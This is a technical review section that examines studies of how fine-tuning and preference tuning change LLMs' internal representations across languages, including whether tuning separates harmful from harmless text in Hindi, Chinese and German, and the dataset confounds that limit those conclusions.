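### The Hindi exception

In Hindi, tuning reduced the distance between harmful and harmless text in Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and Llama-Guard-3, rather than just increasing it less than in English. The distance rose in Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. The largest fall was in Gemma-3, from 1.244 to 0.394. By the same conversion to error rates, a classifier would have mislabelled 6 per cent of the Hindi sentences before tuning and 19 per cent afterwards.

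The other scores also show the decline in both Gemma models. In Gemma-2, the silhouette fell from 0.21 to 0.09 and the between-class share of variance from 14.9 to 8.0 per cent. In Gemma-3, the share fell from 18.0 to 10.7 per cent. The result is less clear for Llama-3.1, where the distance fell by almost a third but the between-class share stayed at 16.5 per cent and the silhouette barely changed, from 0.231 to 0.225. The averages of the two groups therefore stayed about as far apart relative to the total spread, so the fall in the distance may reflect a change in the groups' shapes.

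A smaller Hindi distance after tuning is weak evidence that these models became worse at recognising harmful Hindi. Meta trained Llama-Guard-3 specifically to detect unsafe content and lists Hindi among its supported languages, yet its Hindi distance is less than half that of its base model. Its Chinese distance rose from 0.003 to 0.158, although Chinese is not on the list. If the distance measured the ability to recognise harm, training a safety classifier would have damaged that ability in a supported language and improved it in an unsupported one. The Hindi distance in the base model more likely reflects some other difference between the two sets of sentences.

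The base models support the same conclusion. In four of the five, the distance between harmful and harmless text is larger in Hindi than in English, and in Llama-2 it is five times as large. Llama-2 was trained on text that was almost 90 per cent English, so it is unlikely to recognise abuse better in Hindi. The distance also remains larger in Hindi than in German in five of the seven tuned models, even though German is much more similar to English. An effect that spread from English to the most similar languages would make the distance larger in German.

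### Pairs that differ by a word or two

Harmful and harmless sentences picked at random may differ in topic, length and source as well as in harmfulness. Verma and Bharadwaj therefore ran a harder test on pairs of a toxic sentence and its polite rewrite. The rewrites are hard negatives, meaning harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones.

*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes how such pairs were collected for nine languages. Annotators rewrote each toxic sentence to remove the offensive wording but keep the content. One German sentence about a terrible year became "Was für ein schlechtes Jahr" ("What a bad year"). In a Hindi sentence, लोग ("people") replaced an obscene insult, and the rest stayed the same. The aim was 1,000 pairs per language. The Hindi pairs came from Indian social media posts and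 the English pairs from a collection of online comments, so they are not translations of each other.

In Llama-2, toxic English sentences remained separated from their rewrites in a two-dimensional plot. Hindi sentences showed no clear separation in either the base or the tuned version. Each toxic sentence and its rewrite share a topic and source, so the English result is good evidence that the model represents offensive wording itself. The Hindi result suggests that at least some of the separation in the main data came from other differences between the sentences.

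But the plot alone cannot show that Llama-2 represents the Hindi insults and their rewrites alike. Content varies a great deal between pairs and hardly at all within them, so it probably dominates the first two components. If every rewrite moved a sentence's hidden state by the same small amount in the same direction, the two groups would still overlap in the plot. Subtracting the hidden states within each pair and checking whether the differences point in a common direction would reveal such a shift. Verma and Bharadwaj do not report that test, and their published plots of the pairs cover only Llama-2. A model that supports Hindi, such as Llama-3.1, might well distinguish the insults from their rewrites better.

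### Different languages, different data

Verma and Bharadwaj acknowledge that they studied only safety, three languages besides English, and 5,000 sentences per language. They do not discuss whether the sentences are comparable across languages, and the data's documentation shows that they are not.

TextDetox, the project that published the main dataset, took each language's sentences from different existing collections, so the text is not parallel. The English sentences come from the Jigsaw and Unitary AI toxicity datasets, and the German ones from three collections of political and other social media comments. The Hindi sentences come from a dataset of hostile posts and a 2019 hate speech competition. Judging by file size, the German texts are on average more than twice as long as the English ones. The four sets of text therefore differ in topic, length and kind of toxicity as well as in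 language.

The way the Hindi data were collected may explain the large distances in base models. For *Hostility Detection Dataset in Hindi*, Bhardwaj, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) gathered hostile posts by searching for swear words, tracing false stories and following accounts that spread hatred. Their non-hostile posts came mainly from trusted outlets such as the BBC's Hindi service, and only about 600 of the 4,358 came from ordinary unverified users. A model could separate most of these posts by distinguishing news headlines from angry messages, without representing harm.

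The posts also differ in form. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 32 per cent more punctuation marks in the non-hostile posts, and *Hostility Detection and Covid-19 Fake News Detection in Social Media* (2021), an analysis of the same dataset, found more hashtags and links in them. These features could strongly affect the final layer of a base model, because the model would predict a different next token after a headline that normally ends in a link than after an insult. A tuned model, which has learned to reply to messages, may give these cues less weight. That would reduce the Hindi distance even if the model's recognition of harm stayed the same or improved. Researchers could test this hypothesis by removing links and hashtags and taking both kinds of post from the same accounts.

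Removing surface marks might not be enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted links, emojis and most punctuation before running the posts through multilingual BERT, an older language model without preference tuning. A linear classifier trained on its hidden states still distinguished hostile from non-hostile posts with an F1 score of 84 per cent. The classifier could have used hostility itself, topic or style, but the result shows that a model can separate these Hindi posts well without safety tuning.

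The label "hostile" covers fake news as well as abuse. Fake news accounts for 1,638 of the 3,834 hostile posts, including a calmly worded false report that a minister had bone cancer. A model would have to know that the report was false to recognise it as harmful. TextDetox does not break down its Hindi sample by source or category, so the share of fake news in the experiment is unknown.

Chinese has nearly the opposite problem. According to Dementieva and colleagues, the Chinese comments come from ToxiCN, a collection of social media posts about gender, race, region and LGBTQ issues. If the toxic and non-toxic comments come from similar discussions, topic does little to separate them. The sampling may have made the task even harder. For the paired data, Dementieva and colleagues chose comments with one to five toxic words and a very high score from a toxicity classifier. They then drew the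 main dataset from the remaining texts, which would leave out many of the most explicit Chinese comments.

This would explain why the Chinese distance is low even in Qwen-2.5. It was 0.021 before tuning and 0.023 afterwards, while the English distance rose to 0.837. The model comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a lack of Chinese training data is unlikely to be the reason.

The data cannot explain all the differences, because Qwen-2.5's base version had a Hindi distance of only 0.031 on the same posts that gave Gemma-3 a distance of 1.244. Either Qwen-2.5 represents these posts differently or the ten components miss the relevant directions. Both versions of each model also processed the same sentences, so any change between them must come from the change in the model. But the choice of sentences affects how large that change appears, so comparisons between languages mix the effects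 of tuning and data.

The same metric varies greatly between text collections, even within English. Haldar and colleagues' starting models had distances between 1.14 and 2.10 on their English prompts, while the base models in the table lie between 0.035 and 0.304. The models and sample sizes also differ, but the gap is large enough to make comparing absolute distances measured on different texts risky.

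A fairer comparison would use translations of the same harmful and harmless sentences. Translators would have to preserve each sentence's offensiveness as well as its meaning, because an insult can become milder or harsher in another language. Native speakers could rate the translations beforehand. Without this check, a smaller distance in Hindi might mean only that the Hindi translations were more polite.

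### More than preference tuning changed

Verma and Bharadwaj compare base models with their tuned versions, so any change combines the effects of SFT and preference tuning. They label the base models $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in the DPO formula normally stands for the SFT model, so readers could think the comparisons isolate preference tuning. If the SFT examples include refusals, SFT could separate harmful from harmless text before preference tuning begins. Measuring the intermediate SFT model would show how much each stage contributes, but developers often do not release it.

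The English experiments show that preference tuning can increase the separation without further SFT. Haldar and colleagues started from a version of Llama-2 that had already gone through SFT, and DPO raised its distance from 2.01 to 3.67. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) compares three ways of tuning the same Qwen base model. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers produced weaker separation than training on a fixed set of answers or on a mixture of the two. Differences between Llama-2 and Gemma-3 may therefore come from their training methods as much as from how they handle each language.

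Llama-Guard-3 is trained to output a verdict on a text, so its result is a useful check on what the distance measures but weak evidence about preference tuning in a chat model. Counting it as another tuned model overstates the evidence for the Hindi decline. The Hindi distance fell in three of the other five models, and in one of those three the other scores barely changed.

The choice of the final layer raises another problem. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) studied three tuned models in eight languages and found almost no information about harmfulness in early layers and most of it in late layers, which supports looking near the end of the model. But the layer where the signal peaked varied with the language. For harmful text in the Llama model, it was layer 19 in English and layer 27 in Vietnamese. A single layer may therefore be the peak for one language but far from the peak for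 another.

The final layer may also reflect the reply that a tuned model is about to give. If the model has learned to begin a refusal after harmful English text, the upcoming refusal will help to separate the harmful and harmless English groups. In Hindi, the model may distinguish the two groups just as well in its middle layers but fail to produce a refusal, or it may not distinguish them at all. Both problems could give the same small distance at the final layer, but they call for different remedies. Comparing all the layers would help to tell them apart.

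### Separation within languages is not distance between them

This experiment addresses only one of the three possible outcomes of tuning, that the model adds a distinction within each language. The data cannot be used to measure cross-lingual similarity because the sentences are not translations of one another.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, nonetheless cites the experiment as showing that safety-relevant features cluster around high-resource regions of the hidden-state space. Verma and Bharadwaj identified no such regions and did not test a low-resource language. Their abstract contrasts high-resource and low-resource languages, but they describe Hindi, Chinese and German as medium-resource in their list of limitations.

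The paper's main conclusion is that developers need to fine-tune models for safety in each language. The results justify testing each language, because a large gain at the final layer in English does not guarantee one in other languages. They give weaker support for tuning in each language. The experiment did not compare tuning in English with tuning in Hindi, and it included no refusal rates to show whether a smaller distance led to less safe answers.

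Evidence from model outputs suggests that language-specific tuning is not always necessary. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), DPO on English data alone made several multilingual models produce less toxic text in other languages. The effect was larger for languages in which the model matched English sentences more accurately with their translations, which suggests that closeness between languages helps to predict the size of the effect. The four-language experiment did not measure this closeness. The 2024 study covered only high- and medium-resource languages, and writing fewer toxic continuations is a different skill from recognising toxic input.

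## Do languages move closer together or further apart in tuned models?

Three studies have compared base and tuned models on the same content in several languages and found no sign that tuning collapses other languages into English. The clearest shift toward English occurred in the last few layers of Llama-3.1-8B, on a task where every answer had to be in English.

### The same attention heads before and after tuning

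Each attention layer contains several heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether languages rely on the same heads to make a verb agree with its subject. Spanish changes the verb for almost every person, English only adds an "s" after "he" or "she", and Chinese doesn't change the verb at all.

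The experiment uses activation patching on pairs of prompts. A Spanish prompt asks for the present tense of *meter* ("to put") and gives the pronoun *yo* ("I"), which requires *meto*. Its partner gives *tú* ("you"), which requires *metes*. Both forms begin with the token "met", so the model only has to choose between "o" and "es". The researchers run the *yo* prompt but replace the output of one head with that head's output from the *tú* prompt. They then compute how much of the difference between the two prompts this restores:

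$$M=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{yo}}}{\Delta_{\text{tú}}-\Delta_{\text{yo}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's score for "es" minus its score for "o". If $\Delta$ is 5 on the *tú* prompt and −5 on the *yo* prompt, and patching a head raises $\Delta$ on the *yo* prompt to −3, that head recovers 0.2 of the difference.

Repeating this for every head gives a map of the heads that matter for agreement in one language. Gidi and colleagues correlated the maps of different languages, ignoring whether a head helped or hindered the correct form. Across six base models, the correlation between languages with overt agreement averaged 0.59. English maps were more similar to those of the other languages when the English verb needed an "s", so the overlap depends partly on whether both languages require the same grammatical step.

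They then compared five base models with their tuned versions, using 16 languages that did not include Hindi. The correlations changed only modestly, and in different directions in different models. This stability is informative because the measure can detect change: the correlations tended to rise during the pretraining of BLOOM, an open multilingual model.

Gidi and colleagues call all five cases instruction tuning, but the tuned models had different kinds of training:

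| Base model | Tuned version | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 1.7B | BLOOMZ | No, supervised training on many tasks |
| Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 IT | Yes |
| Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 Chat | Yes |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral Instruct v0.1 | No, as far as its developer has disclosed |
| Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 Instruct | Yes |

Only three of the five pairs can therefore reveal anything about preference tuning, and those three models also went through SFT.

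The correlations measure where a computation happens, which is different from the distance between hidden states. A head could read the subject's person from the same direction in Spanish and Russian while the two languages moved apart along other directions. The researchers also kept only verbs that each model conjugated correctly, so the comparison would miss damage that made a tuned model conjugate verbs incorrectly. And preference data rarely concern verb endings. Stable agreement heads are good evidence that tuning leaves basic grammar alone, but weak evidence about circuits that tuning is meant to change, such as those for refusal.

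### Closer to English in the last layers

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*. They gave models an English passage and a question about it in one of 11 other languages, including Hindi, and told them to copy the answer from the passage. The questions came from XQuAD, which has the same 1,190 questions in each language. The models included Llama-3.1-8B, its Instruct version, and a version they tuned themselves on Tülu 3, a set of instruction examples.

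Tuning improved performance much more on non-English questions than on English ones. On a scale from 0 to 100 measuring overlap with the correct answer, the base model averaged 49.0 on non-English questions, the Instruct version 72.1 and the researchers' own version 70.8. On English questions, the base model scored 76.0, and tuning added two or three points.

To see what had changed inside the model, Gao and colleagues computed a similarity ratio at every layer:

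$$S(\text{en},x)=\frac{\text{mean cosine between the English and } x \text{ versions of a question}}{\text{mean cosine between different questions in } x}$$

Here $x$ is the other language. The denominator provides a baseline for anisotropy.

The main difference appeared at the final token of the prompt, whose hidden state determines the first word of the answer. In both the base and tuned models, similarity to English leveled off in the middle layers. In the base model, it then fell sharply for every language in the last few of the 32 layers. In both tuned versions, it fell much less, except for languages written in the Latin alphabet, where it rose. Gao and colleagues describe and plot these differences but don't report their size, so it is unclear whether they exceed the rerun band.

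This convergence may come from the shared output language rather than from English pulling the other languages in. The last layers prepare the output, and in this task the output should be the same English words whatever the language of the question. A base model might still give some probability to answering in Hindi, even when English is more likely. A tuned model follows the instruction to answer in English more consistently, which would make the final hidden states more alike. The same tuned model might not show this convergence if it were asked to answer in Hindi.

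Like the raw cosine, the ratio can rise even when the languages stay where they are. In the earlier example with a language offset of 3 and a third coordinate of 20, doubling the content coordinate raises the ratio from 0.961 to 0.975. Something similar could have happened in Llama-3.1. In a separate test, the researchers estimated which part of the passage most influenced the first word of the answer. For questions in other languages, that part contained the correct answer 68 per cent of the time in the base model and 83 per cent in the Instruct version. If the tuned model's final states contain more information about the answer, they will be less similar for different questions and more similar for translations of the same question.

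The base and tuned curves may average over different questions, which adds some uncertainty to the comparison. Each curve covers only questions that the model answered reasonably well in all languages, and Gao and colleagues' definition implies that they selected these questions separately for each model.

The pattern was different at other tokens. The passage is in English in every condition, but the prompt also contains two worked examples with questions in the other language. After tuning, the passage's hidden states depended more on the language of those examples. They were less similar to the English condition when the examples were in Spanish or Romanian than when they were in Arabic or Vietnamese. For the question's tokens, similarity to English peaked about a third of the way through the network, as it already had in the base model. Gao and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms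 the stage that encodes the question, while later training forms the stage that retrieves the answer.

Their own tuned version was trained only on instruction examples, yet its last layers changed in much the same way as those of the Instruct version. SFT can therefore produce this shift without preference tuning.

The link to behaviour is less clear in the 70-billion-parameter model. Its similarity to English still fell sharply in the last layers after tuning, but its average score on questions in other languages rose from 58.7 to 73.1. In the base version, 60 per cent of the wrong answers were in the wrong language, compared with 0.2 per cent in the Instruct version, so much of the improvement may have come simply from answering in English as instructed. A model can evidently become much better at this task without its last layers resembling those of the smaller tuned model.

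### Language vectors that still work after tuning

If tuning had rearranged how the model represents languages, a direction that separates English from Indonesian in the base model should represent something different in the tuned model. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*.

They ran FLORES-200 sentences through the base model, took the hidden states at the middle layer and averaged them over each sentence. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, reduced the 896 dimensions to 100. The average for each language in this smaller space, converted back to the original dimensions, became its language vector $v$. As in *CLaS-Bench*, they then added the difference between two languages' vectors to the hidden states:

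$$h'=h+\alpha\,(v_{\text{target}}-v_{\text{source}})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Repeating the extraction with the Instruct version gave a second set of vectors, so there were two sets to try on the tuned model.

The test measured language confusion, a model's tendency to answer in a language other than the one requested. The prompts were in English and asked for an answer in another language. The table gives the tuned model's pass rate, which takes into account both whole lines and single words in the wrong language.

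| Where the shift was added | Vectors from the base model | Vectors from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Prompt | 76.1 | 73.3 |
| Answer | 75.6 | 74.0 |
| Prompt and answer | 81.5 | 81.0 |

Vectors from the base model worked at least as well in the tuned model as the tuned model's own. If tuning had changed the direction of the English–Indonesian difference, adding the base model's vector would have pushed the hidden states somewhere unrelated to Indonesian. Lopo and colleagues infer that instruction tuning and preference tuning preserve the relative positions of the languages.

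The result supports that inference for directions but not for distances. In the two-coordinate version of the earlier example, sentence A is at (3, 1) in English and (−3, 1) in Hindi, so the base model's shift from English to Hindi is (−6, 0). If tuning moved the two languages together, to (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the tuned model's shift would be only (−2, 0). With $\alpha=0.5$, the old shift would move the tuned model's English point to (−2, 1), well onto the Hindi side, while the new shift would move it to (0, 1), halfway between the two languages. The old vectors would then control the output better because the languages had converged.

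Lopo and colleagues' base vectors scored slightly higher in all three settings, by 0.6 to 2.8 points, but with a single small model, that may well be chance. Comparing the lengths of the language differences in the base and tuned models would be a more direct test, because shorter differences in the tuned model would indicate convergence at that layer. The pass rates alone are compatible with languages moving moderately closer together or further apart, but they make a wholesale rearrangement unlikely.

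### A conjecture about reasoning models

Some papers say that tuning brings the representations of other languages close to English, but don't compare a tuned model with its base. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, studied three models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 models on reasoning written by its larger model, R1. The models solved 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, writing out their reasoning in the language of the problem. Liu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at successive points and compared the last token's hidden state with the hidden state at the same point in the English version.

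The model's representations of languages with plenty of training text, such as German, Russian and Chinese, were closest to those of English. German stayed close even when the model answered incorrectly. Swahili was less similar to English whether the answer was right or wrong, and relatively closer to the other languages. Liu and colleagues suggest that English-centred post-training changed the model's representation of Swahili less, leaving it closer to its pretrained form.

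Liu and colleagues measured hidden-state similarity only in the three distilled models, so this explanation is a conjecture. The same ordering may have existed before any tuning. Tezuka and Inoue found a similar ordering in LLaMA3-8B, which was not trained on R1's reasoning. Liu and colleagues also note that related languages may be more similar for linguistic reasons.

The model also wrote its own reasoning in each language, so the texts compared were not translations of each other. At 30 per cent of the way through, the English version might already have multiplied two numbers while the Swahili version was still restating the problem. Lower similarity could therefore reflect differences in the reasoning itself as well as in how the model represents the same reasoning. A cleaner test would translate one fixed solution into every language and run the translations through both the original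 Qwen2.5 model and the distilled version.

Their accuracy results offer some indirect support for the idea that this kind of training favours English. They compared three models tuned from the same 32-billion-parameter base, averaging each model's accuracy over all the points where they cut off its reasoning.

| Model | English | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
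| R1-distilled Qwen | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Nemotron | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The two models trained specifically for reasoning did better than the Instruct version in English and worse in Swahili and Telugu. This gap in behaviour could widen even if the representations of the languages didn't move, for instance if training improved steps that the model carries out reliably only on English text. Even if a comparison with the base model confirmed the conjecture, it would be weak evidence about preference tuning, because DeepSeek produced the distilled models by SFT.

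### What a collapse toward English would look like

The tuned models that researchers have checked do not show the effects expected from a full collapse, in which hidden states for Hindi text would lose the offset that distinguishes them from English. After such a collapse, language vectors should stop working, and the languages should no longer separate before output. Language vectors worked on Lopo and colleagues' model and, in *CLaS-Bench*, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

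The late separation also persists. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct reasoning problems in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. The models' representations of translations of the same problem converged and then separated late, as usual. Their representations of different problems in the same language did the opposite, growing less alike at first and more alike at the end. Both models therefore still group texts by language just before they answer.

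Shao and colleagues' curves don't include base models, so they cannot show whether tuning weakened this late separation. Together with the retrieval results, though, they suggest that last-layer similarity depends heavily on the language of the coming answer. The hidden states separate when each prompt leads to an answer in its own language, but tuning keeps them together for longer when all the answers must be in English.

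The language offset persists in the middle layers, so high similarity there is not evidence of collapse either. In the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Lopo and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.92 between translations at the middle layer, yet a linear classifier identified the language of FLORES-200 sentences with an F1 score of 92 per cent.

A smaller shift toward English is still possible. The direct comparisons used three different measures, mostly on models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and every base and tuned pair dates from 2024 or earlier. Detecting a small shift would require repeating the training runs and comparing the base, SFT and preference-tuned models at every layer on the same parallel text. Each model would have to be asked to answer in English and then in the language of the prompt.

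There is little evidence so far that preference tuning helps English updates carry over to other languages by first making the languages' representations more similar. If a refusal learned in English works in Hindi, it probably relies on similarities from pretraining. Even a measurable shift in similarity might not change behaviour much. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation between a language pair's similarity and how well the model used examples in one language to solve tasks in the other averaged only 0.16 across four datasets, ranging from −0.14 to 0.53.

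## How the language of the fine-tuning data changes the representations

Comparing the base and tuned versions of released chat models cannot isolate the effect of the training language, because developers train these models on mixtures of languages that they seldom describe in full. Experiments that control the training language avoid this problem. In some of them, fine-tuning on one language separated languages that the model had previously mixed, but in others it improved performance in languages absent from the training data.

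Wilie and colleagues found the clearest case of separation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B ten times on translations of the same maths problems, using one language each time, and measured how much the hidden states of 31 languages mixed at every layer.

### Scoring how much languages mix

Their measure, Interlingual Local Overlap, uses FLORES-200 sentences, 997 per language. For each sentence $x_i^\ell$ in language $\ell$, it finds the ten nearest hidden states among all the languages' sentences and lists the other languages they belong to, $\mathcal N(x_i^\ell)$. Three quantities follow:

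$$B_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\big[\,|\mathcal N(x_i^\ell)|\ge 5\,\big],\qquad R_\ell=\frac{1}{30}\Big|\bigcup_i \mathcal N(x_i^\ell)\Big|,\qquad \mathrm{ILO}_\ell=\frac{2B_\ell R_\ell}{B_\ell+R_\ell}$$

$B_\ell$ is the share of the $N$ sentences that have at least five other languages among their neighbours. $R_\ell$ is the share of the 30 other languages that appear as a neighbour of any sentence in $\ell$. The score for $\ell$ is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Suppose 60 per cent of Hindi sentences have five or more other languages among their neighbours, and 24 of the 30 other languages appear at least once. Hindi then scores $2(0.6)(0.8)/1.4\approx 0.69$. A layer's score is the average over all languages.

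Unlike CKA, this score depends on the offset between languages. In the earlier four-point example, English A's nearest neighbour is English B when the offset is above 1 and Hindi A when it is below 1. But the neighbours don't have to be translations. A Hindi sentence about water would count as well mixed if it lay among unrelated sentences from five other languages. $R_\ell$ can also reach its maximum easily, because the 997 Hindi sentences have 9,970 neighbours in total and a language needs to appear among them only once to count. The score therefore mostly shows whether languages occupy the same region, and is weak evidence of whether their translations match.

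### Training on one language

After single-language fine-tuning, the overlap score fell from as early as layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B and never returned to its original level in later layers. In Gemma-2 9B, the fall began at layer 6. Wilie and colleagues published these scores only as curves, which show the direction of the change and the layers affected more clearly than the size of the change.

The same models were also tested on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in each of 11 languages. English training raised Llama's accuracy from 17.6 to 43.2 per cent in English and from 16.0 to 37.2 per cent in German, but lowered it from 11.6 to 6.4 per cent in Bengali. Training on any of the other eight non-Bengali languages also lowered accuracy in Bengali, which was only 0.8 per cent after training on Chinese.

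The damage is therefore not specific to English. English was the best single training language for transfer. Accuracy on languages outside the training data averaged 20.4 per cent after English training and 9.2 per cent after Bengali training.

The experiment did not include a run on all ten languages together, so it is hard to tell whether the languages separated because the data were in one language or because they were all maths problems. Results from the released tuned models suggest that tuning does not always separate languages. Wilie and colleagues also computed average neuron-wise correlation, which correlates each coordinate of the hidden state across translations and averages the results. Eight of the ten most similar language pairs were the same in Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version. The two new pairs in the Instruct version, English–Swedish and English–Spanish, both include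 English, which might indicate a slight shift toward it. In Gemma-2, the ten most similar pairs were the same in both versions.

### Freezing the early layers

If the damage begins in the early layers, freezing them, so that training cannot change their parameters, should help. Wilie and colleagues repeated the training with the first 4, 8, 12 or 16 of Llama's 32 layers frozen. The table gives MGSM accuracy in per cent. All columns except the last are for the model trained on English.

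| Frozen layers | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu | All 11 languages | All 11, averaged over ten training languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| First 4 | 41.2 | 17.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 28.0 | 21.6 |
| First 8 | 42.0 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 17.6 | 29.3 | 22.4 |
| First 12 | 46.8 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 28.5 | 23.1 |
| First 16 | 40.4 | 16.0 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 23.7 | 19.0 |

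Freezing 12 layers during English training tripled Bengali accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without lowering English accuracy. The 14-point gain is too large to be sampling error on 250 problems. The best number of layers to freeze is less certain, since 12 did best on average but 8 did best for the English-trained model.

Freezing 4, 8 or 12 layers also kept the overlap score at or above its original level throughout the model. The score could not change in the frozen layers, because the same parameters applied to the same text give the same hidden states. But the layers above them also kept their overlap, even though training could change their parameters. Those layers apparently separate languages less when the languages stay well mixed in their input.

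The model trained with 16 frozen layers had less overlap in its later layers than the ordinarily fine-tuned model, but its average accuracy was slightly higher, at 19.0 against 17.7 per cent. Overlap in the later layers therefore does not determine accuracy on its own.

In every frozen run, the researchers fixed the token vectors, the final normalisation and the output matrix as well as the early layers. With only four layers frozen, average accuracy rose by 3.9 points, out of a maximum gain of 5.4. Some of that gain may come from the fixed token vectors, which matter particularly for a language such as Bengali that never appears in the English training data. A run that froze only the three non-layer components and trained all 32 layers would separate their effect from that of freezing the early layers.

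Wilie and colleagues warn that their score does not predict transfer, because a model can mix languages well and still lose what it needs for a task. Holmström and colleagues found a strong correlation with transfer, but they measured it only in base models.

### Preference tuning on one language can help the others

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) got a different result on the same benchmark in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* Their main model, MistralMathOctopus-7B, had already been trained with supervised fine-tuning on maths problems in ten languages. They then applied DPO, using a method called MAPO to generate the preferences automatically. The model writes several answers to a question in, say, Chinese, and a separate translation model computes how probable each one is as a translation of the model's English answer. Of any two answers, the more probable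 one is preferred.

Training on Chinese alone raised accuracy from 43.6 to 49.6 per cent in Bengali and from 56.8 to 68.8 per cent in French. The average over ten languages rose from 57.8 to 64.1 per cent. Training on all nine non-English languages raised the average less, to 62.0 per cent, but this comparison may understate the benefit of multilingual training. If every run lasted the stated 1,000 steps of 16 examples, the Chinese run went through its 10,000 preference pairs more than once, while the nine-language run used less than a fifth of its 90,000.

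Single-language data therefore does not necessarily harm other languages. But the contrast with Wilie and colleagues cannot be credited to preference tuning alone, since the two experiments differ in almost every other respect:

- **Starting model.** MistralMathOctopus could already solve these problems in all ten languages, whereas Llama-3.1-8B was a base model.
- **Size of the updates.** Wilie and colleagues used a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, which is 80 times the rate in the DPO experiment. Zhang and colleagues also trained only small added matrices (a method called LoRA) instead of all the parameters.
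- **Target.** MAPO rewards Chinese answers for matching English ones, so English affects the training even when every training answer is in Chinese.

### Neurons for one language, several or all

To see what the training changed, Zhang and colleagues counted neurons, the individual units of each layer's feed-forward network. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state. A neuron that is active for both Swahili and German changes both languages' hidden states along the same line, so sharing more neurons could make those hidden states more similar.

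They first measured $p_k$, the share of tokens in answers in language $k$ for which a neuron's activation was positive. They then gave each neuron the score

$$s=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k-\lambda\max_k p_k,\qquad q_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The first term is the entropy of the neuron's activity across languages. It is 0 if the neuron is active for only one language and highest if the neuron is equally active for all. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, lowers the score of neurons that are often active in at least one language. The researchers kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest scores and counted the languages in which each neuron's activity exceeded a high threshold.

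A neuron is language-specific if it is above the threshold in exactly one of the ten languages, language-related if it is above the threshold in two to nine, and general if it is above the threshold in all ten. The usual definition of "language-specific" is looser and also includes neurons shared by a few languages.

Before DPO, English had only 46 language-specific and 603 language-related neurons, while the other languages averaged 613 and 2,006. Switching off English's neurons hardly affected accuracy in English, although switching off another language's neurons usually harmed that language most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that almost every other language also uses the neurons that English uses, so the method classes them as general. This would fit the evidence that the middle layers lean toward English. Some neurons may also look general because worked maths solutions use the same digits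 and symbols in every language.

Training on Chinese and German left those two languages with an average of 37 fewer language-specific neurons and 232 more language-related ones. The other languages changed almost as much, with 36 fewer and 205 more. The shift towards shared neurons did not depend on whether a language was in the preference data.

The changes also varied with depth. In the early layers, language-specific and language-related neurons became more common and general ones less common. General neurons increased in the middle layers, where the other two kinds remained almost absent. In the layers near the end, the model came to rely more on language-related neurons than on language-specific ones. In the last layer, both declined and general neurons increased.

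Changing the test data can alter which neurons fall into each category as much as DPO does, or more. Of the language-specific neurons found before DPO, 95.6 per cent remained language-specific afterwards, but the overlap was 80.7 per cent when the same model was tested on a different set of maths problems. For language-related neurons, the overlap was about the same after DPO (92.1 per cent) as after a change of test set (92.3 per cent). A neuron just below the threshold can also change category after a tiny change in activity. The counts are suggestive evidence of more sharing, but they don't show that hidden states moved closer together. Comparing the hidden states of translations in the same models would test that directly.

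### Where translation training changes the model

The number of language-selective neurons can also rise when a model specialises in one language. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (Gain, Singh and Ekbal, 2026) trained eight separate models from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, each to translate in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. The training sets were large, with 10.1 million sentence pairs for Hindi and almost 5 million for Telugu. The table shows these neuron counts before and after training.

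| Language | Read by the model (translating into English) | Written by the model (translating from English) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 542 → 1,004 | 697 → 743 |
| Bengali | 701 → 827 | 665 → 780 |
| Tamil | 950 → 2,562 | 557 → 1,370 |
| Telugu | 546 → 1,094 | 574 → 706 |

All eight counts rose, whereas the language-specific counts in the DPO experiment fell slightly. The two sets of counts aren't directly comparable, because Gain and colleagues did not separate neurons specific to one language from those shared by several. Still, supervised training on a single language pair does not encourage sharing neurons with other languages, while MAPO explicitly rewards agreement with English.

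The paper also reports a sharp rise in the number of neurons identified on the English side when models translate into English, for example from 1,680 to 3,472 for the Hindi model. This is weak evidence of specialisation by language, because the text on that side is English in all four cases. The method can only pick out neurons that react differently to English translations from different source languages, such as Hindi and Tamil.

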